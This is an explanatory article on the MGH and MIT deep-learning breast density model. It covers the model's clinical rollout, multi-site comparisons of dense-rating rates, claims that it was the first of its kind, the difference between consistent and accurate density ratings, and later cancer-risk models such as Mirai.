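In October 2018, Brian Dontchos, Lehman and colleagues installed the model at a community practice affiliated with MGH, where both academic and community radiologists read mammograms. Gastounioti and colleagues report that, across 2,174 mammograms, the academic radiologists accepted the model's dense or non-dense result 94.9% of the time and the community radiologists 90.7%. The difference is unsurprising because the model had learned from MGH's readings, and community radiologists may draw the line between B and C differently.

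The share of mammograms that radiologists called dense fell from 47.0% before the model's installation to 41.0% after it. At that rate, 60 fewer women in every 1,000 get the letter about dense breasts. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the model caused the whole fall, because a new radiologist or a change in the patients' ages could have produced some of it.

### Two sites with the model and one without

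Dontchos and colleagues tested this with 85,124 consecutive screening mammograms from three sites, taken from January to September 2017 and in the same months of 2019. According to *Impact of a deep learning model to reduce variation and costs* (2021), a conference abstract about the same comparison, site A is the academic practice where the group developed the model, and site B is the community practice where it first tested the model outside MGH. Site C is another affiliated community practice, which never had the model. The abstract dates the installations at sites A and B to late 2017 and the full paper dates them to 2018, but both dates fall between the two periods compared.

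| Site | Density model | Adjusted odds ratio for a dense rating, 2019 against 2017 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (MGH) | yes | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| B (community) | yes | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| C (community) | no | 1.13 | 1.01 to 1.27 |

The odds are the number of dense ratings for each non-dense one. If 47% of mammograms are rated dense, the odds are 47 to 53, or 0.89. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.81 gives 0.72, which corresponds to about 42% dense. This is close to the 41.0% in the first study, as expected, because both figures come from the same practice. The change at MGH was much smaller. An odds ratio of 0.93 would lower a hospital's share of dense ratings from 45% to about 43%.

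Dense ratings rose at site C while they fell at the other two practices. This strengthens the case that the model lowered them, because anything that affected all three practices, such as a regional change in how radiologists graded, should have affected site C too. If site C shows what would have happened without the model, the odds of a dense rating at MGH were 0.93 / 1.13 = 0.82 times what they would otherwise have been, and the odds at site B were 0.72 times.

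That is a big assumption to rest on one practice. Site C was already unusual in 2017, when the odds of a dense rating there, adjusted for age and race, were 2.01 times those at site B. By 2019 the ratio had risen to 2.83. Radiologists differ so much that one joining or leaving could shift a small practice's figures, and the confidence intervals do not account for that. More of the gap between MGH and site C comes from the rise at site C than from the fall at MGH. Installing the model at several practices in random order, and comparing the earlier ones with those still waiting, would give a firmer answer.

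### Whether fewer dense ratings are better

Dontchos's group argues that accurate density ratings help health systems direct scarce supplemental screening to the right women. The conference abstract adds that the model could reduce the cost of extra tests and prevent unnecessary visits to high-risk clinics. Both arguments depend on the women whose ratings changed from dense to non-dense being correctly reclassified. The abstracts report how ratings changed, but not how many cancers radiologists found or missed in these women.

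More than 30 states have tied wider insurance coverage of supplemental screening to a dense rating, according to AJMC's *Rethinking Supplemental Screening* (2026). A woman with a non-dense rating may therefore get neither the suggestion of an ultrasound or MRI nor the wider coverage for it.

A changed density report could matter a great deal for some women. The Dutch DENSE trial offered MRI only to women with extremely dense breasts (category D) and a normal mammogram. *Clinical concordance between the Gail and Tyrer–Cuzick breast cancer risk models* reports that this halved the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, from 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screenings. But most of the women whose category the model changed were probably near the line between B and C, where the benefit of MRI is less certain.

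AJMC describes a study by Leslie Lamb, Lehman and colleagues that counted false negatives, meaning normal readings followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. The rate was highest, at 3.0 per 1,000 examinations, among women with dense breasts and a high risk score from Mirai, a later MIT and MGH model that predicts cancer. If the 60 women per 1,000 at site B all had that rate, a rough calculation gives one missed cancer among them for about every 5,600 women screened. The true figure is probably lower, because many of them would have had lower risk scores and supplemental screening would not have caught every cancer. On the other hand, the women whose ratings changed avoid the false alarms that extra tests produce.

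Linking the reclassified mammograms to a cancer registry would replace this guesswork with data. If the women reclassified as non-dense had few missed cancers, the lower rate of dense classifications would look beneficial.

### The older definition of density

One possible reason for the fall is that the model applies an out-of-date standard, though this is an inference and not a finding of the follow-up studies. Its training grades predate the 2013 edition of BI-RADS, so it could miss breasts that now count as dense only because a small patch of dense tissue might hide a tumour.

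The direction of the change fits this explanation, and so does its size at site B, where the dense share ended close to the 40% in the training mammograms, although different patients could produce the same match by chance. But most radiologists in Irshad's comparison hardly changed their grading after 2013, so the old and new standards may differ less in practice than in wording. The model could also have lowered the rate simply by leading site B's radiologists to grade more like MGH's.

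Retraining the network on newer readings and running both versions on the same mammograms would distinguish between these explanations. A tool at Yale offers a partial contrast, because its developers trained it on more than 33,000 mammograms graded under the fifth edition, according to AuntMinnie's *AI, radiologists match when it comes to classifying breast density*. Radiologists there also accept or change a suggested category, but they see a confidence rating beside it. If dense ratings did not fall after Yale introduced its tool, the age of MGH's labels would be a more likely explanation for the fall at MGH.

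### Was it the first?

The researchers told MIT News that this was the first time "a deep-learning model of its kind" had been used successfully on real patients in a clinic. Physics World's *Deep-learning algorithm identifies dense tissue in mammograms* repeated the claim, using the phrase "routine clinical practice". Whether the claim is true depends on which models count as "of its kind".

The claim that MGH's model came first is wrong if it covers any deep learning model in radiology. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, ran one on patients' scans from 6 January to 24 March 2017, a year before MGH began. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network looked for bleeding in routine CT scans of the head and moved suspicious ones up the radiologists' queue. It processed 347 scans and moved up 94, and radiologists found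 bleeding in 60 of those. The median wait for a reading was 19 minutes for the scans it moved up and 512 minutes for the rest. In the same paper, published six months before the MIT announcement, Arbabshirani's group wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had put deep learning into a radiology workflow before.

Geisinger's system, though, changed only the order in which radiologists read scans, and its trial lasted under three months. MGH's system ran on every screening mammogram and gave radiologists a density rating that could go straight into the patient's report. A narrower claim, that MGH was the first to use deep learning for routine density assessment, may well be true. Clinics already had commercial software for measuring density, such as Volpara.

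Regulators had also authorised several radiology products by then, but authorisation does not show that hospitals were using them. The FDA cleared Arterys Cardio DL, a program for analysing heart MRI scans, on 5 January 2017. Imaging Technology News' *Zero-footprint deep learning solution provides automated, editable ventricle segmentations for cardiac MRI* (2017) called it the first cleared technology to combine cloud computing and deep learning, although the FDA's own summary mentions only "semi-automatic border detection". In July 2017 the agency authorised a program that helps diagnose breast images, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Viz.ai's stroke detection software*. Viz.ai's stroke software, which alerts doctors to suspicious CT scans, came after the MGH model went into use. It received permission on 13 February 2018, according to Endovascular Today's *FDA Approves Marketing of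 Viz.ai's Stroke Identification Software Application* (2018).

### Regulatory status and current use

It is unclear whether the FDA ever reviewed the MGH model. MIT News, RSNA and the abstract of *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* do not mention clearance. The developers gave their code away instead of selling a product, which may be why FDA review did not come up. The FDA does review commercial density programs. Its summary for one of them, Saige-Density, reproduced by Innolitics, reports that the program matched the consensus of five radiologists on 81.28% of mammograms across the four density categories.

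The sources also don't establish whether MGH still uses the model. Lehman described it as in routine use in October 2018, and the three-site study treats it as in use through September 2019.

Many clinics are replacing standard digital mammograms with synthetic ones, flat images that a computer builds from a tomosynthesis scan. Anant and colleagues trained separate networks for each kind. Their ResNet-50 version matched radiologists' dense or non-dense result on 91.5% of standard images and 89.0% of synthetic ones. A hospital that used the original MGH network on synthetic images without retraining it could see agreement drop by more than this 2.5-point gap, because that network learned only from standard mammograms taken before 2012.

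### Consistent ratings and accurate ones

Newer density software is clearly more consistent than radiologists. Holley, Cardoza and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care*, applied a commercial system, WRDensity, to 214,158 examinations of 61,177 women, each screened at least three times between 2016 and 2021. The software gave 81.0% of the women the same category every time, compared with 56.8% for the radiologists. When breasts were classified only as dense or non-dense, the figures were 89.9% and 76.1%.

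Changes of radiologist explain only part of the difference in consistency between radiologists and the software. Among women whose examinations were all read by the same radiologist, the radiologist's density category stayed constant for 67.0% and the software's for 81.4%. The software's ratings also moved both up and down in fewer women, 4.9% compared with 15.3% for radiologists' ratings. Density rarely rises and falls within a few years, so most of those changes are probably errors.

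A program that put every woman in category C would be perfectly consistent but useless. Consistency compares a program's ratings with each other, so an error it repeats every time doesn't show up. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the ratings with the true density, and Holley's study had no independent measure of that. The study assumed that a woman's density category most likely stayed the same over five years. Several of its authors worked for Whiterabbit.ai, which makes the software.

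When the software's ratings changed in one direction, they fell about four times as often as they rose, compared with a little over twice as often for radiologists' ratings. Density usually falls with age, so the software's changes seem more likely than the radiologists' to be real. This is some evidence that the software did more than repeat the same ratings.

A consistent error can still be worse for an individual woman than an inconsistent one. Suppose her breasts should be classified as dense, and each radiologist has a 70% chance of doing so, independently of the others. After three screenings, she has a 97% chance of having received at least one letter about her dense breasts. If a program wrongly puts her in category B and the radiologists accept it, she may never get that letter.

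The problem also shows up when researchers compare programs. Robertson and colleagues cite an earlier review for the UK National Screening Committee, which found automated methods more repeatable than human readers but concluded that clinics could not use the methods interchangeably. Two programs can each give consistent results and still disagree with each other, in which case at least one must be wrong.

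Robertson's review found good agreement between software and radiologists overall. In 13 studies, Volpara rated 3 percentage points more mammograms dense than radiologists did, with a confidence interval from 3 points fewer to 10 points more. Chance could not explain 98% of the variation between those studies. In Holley's data, WRDensity rated fewer examinations dense than radiologists did (41.8% against 45.8%). Automation does not consistently raise or lower the share of mammograms rated dense, and a hospital that changes its software may change how many women get the letter.

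Software developers or their associates wrote 11 of the 26 studies in the review, and only one study reported participants' ethnicity. Robertson's group concluded that the evidence was too weak for a firm policy recommendation. The missing data on ethnicity matter because body weight distorts BI-RADS grades, and software trained on those grades would reproduce the bias. Shepherd, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *International breast density and cancer risk assessment workshop*, warn that this distortion can lead to too little supplemental screening for Black women and too much for Asian women.

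### From density to cancer risk

The MIT and MGH group soon moved on to predicting which women will develop cancer, a question whose answer can be checked. In 2019 Yala, Lehman and colleagues published *A Deep Learning Mammography-based Model for Improved Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*. They trained networks on mammograms linked to a regional tumour registry, so the labels were now diagnoses instead of radiologists' opinions. The full dataset had 88,994 mammograms from 39,571 women, 3,937 of whom were in the test set.

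| Method of predicting cancer within five years | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram and risk factors | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.75 |
| Mammogram alone | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Risk factors alone | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Tyrer–Cuzick, including density | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.66 |

The combined model predicted breast cancer risk significantly better than Tyrer–Cuzick. The mammogram alone did about as well as traditional risk factors, which suggests that the images contain information about risk that a four-grade density scale leaves out.

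Mirai followed in 2021. It predicts risk over several time periods and can work without a patient's questionnaire. To reduce the effect of differences between mammography machines, its developers trained a second network to identify the machine from Mirai's internal description of the image, and trained Mirai to make that harder. They tested Mirai on patients in Boston, Sweden and Taiwan, though all the images came from Hologic machines.

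Lamb's study then compared Mirai with density on 123,091 mammograms from 67,019 women. Mirai had an area under the curve of 0.71, while the dense or non-dense rating had one of 0.53, barely better than chance. Cancer developed within five years in 3.2% of women with dense breasts and 2.6% of women with non-dense breasts. The rate was 6.0% among women with non-dense breasts and a high Mirai score, and 1.2% among those with dense breasts and a low score. Lamb's group told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that density rules may therefore miss high-risk women and send low-risk women for extra tests.

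The comparison somewhat understates density's value. Younger women tend to have denser breasts but a lower risk of cancer, which hides part of density's effect unless researchers adjust for age. Mirai was also not significantly better than density at predicting false negatives, so density may still be useful for identifying women whose mammograms could miss a tumour.

The promised reduction in extra tests also depends on the threshold. Lamb's group calculated that offering supplemental imaging to women with a Mirai risk above 3.0% would cover 22.7% of examinations and 49.1% of cancers, compared with 41.4% and 46.0% if it were offered to women with dense breasts. But the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, recommend that women consider MRI when their five-year risk exceeds 1.7%, according to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores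 over Time* (2026). Based on the cancer rates that AJMC reports, that lower threshold would cover roughly 60% of the examinations in Lamb's study, more than selecting women by density would.

Selected US institutions already use an FDA-authorised image-based risk model, according to the same RSNA release. The release also identifies Lehman as chief executive of Clairity, a company in this field, so she has a commercial interest in how such models compare with density. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a trial of Mirai at a safety-net provider, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Mirai scored mammograms as soon as they were taken, and staff used the scores to choose women for a faster process.

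Risk scores also show why a constant rating is not always desirable. Lehman's group followed 54,014 women and found that the median score of those who developed cancer rose from 2.1 to 6.6 over about six years, while the others' scores stayed nearly flat. Researchers are developing separate measures for masking. At the workshop that Shepherd's group summarised, James Mainprize presented Mammatus, a tool that estimates directly from a mammogram how much the tissue could hide.
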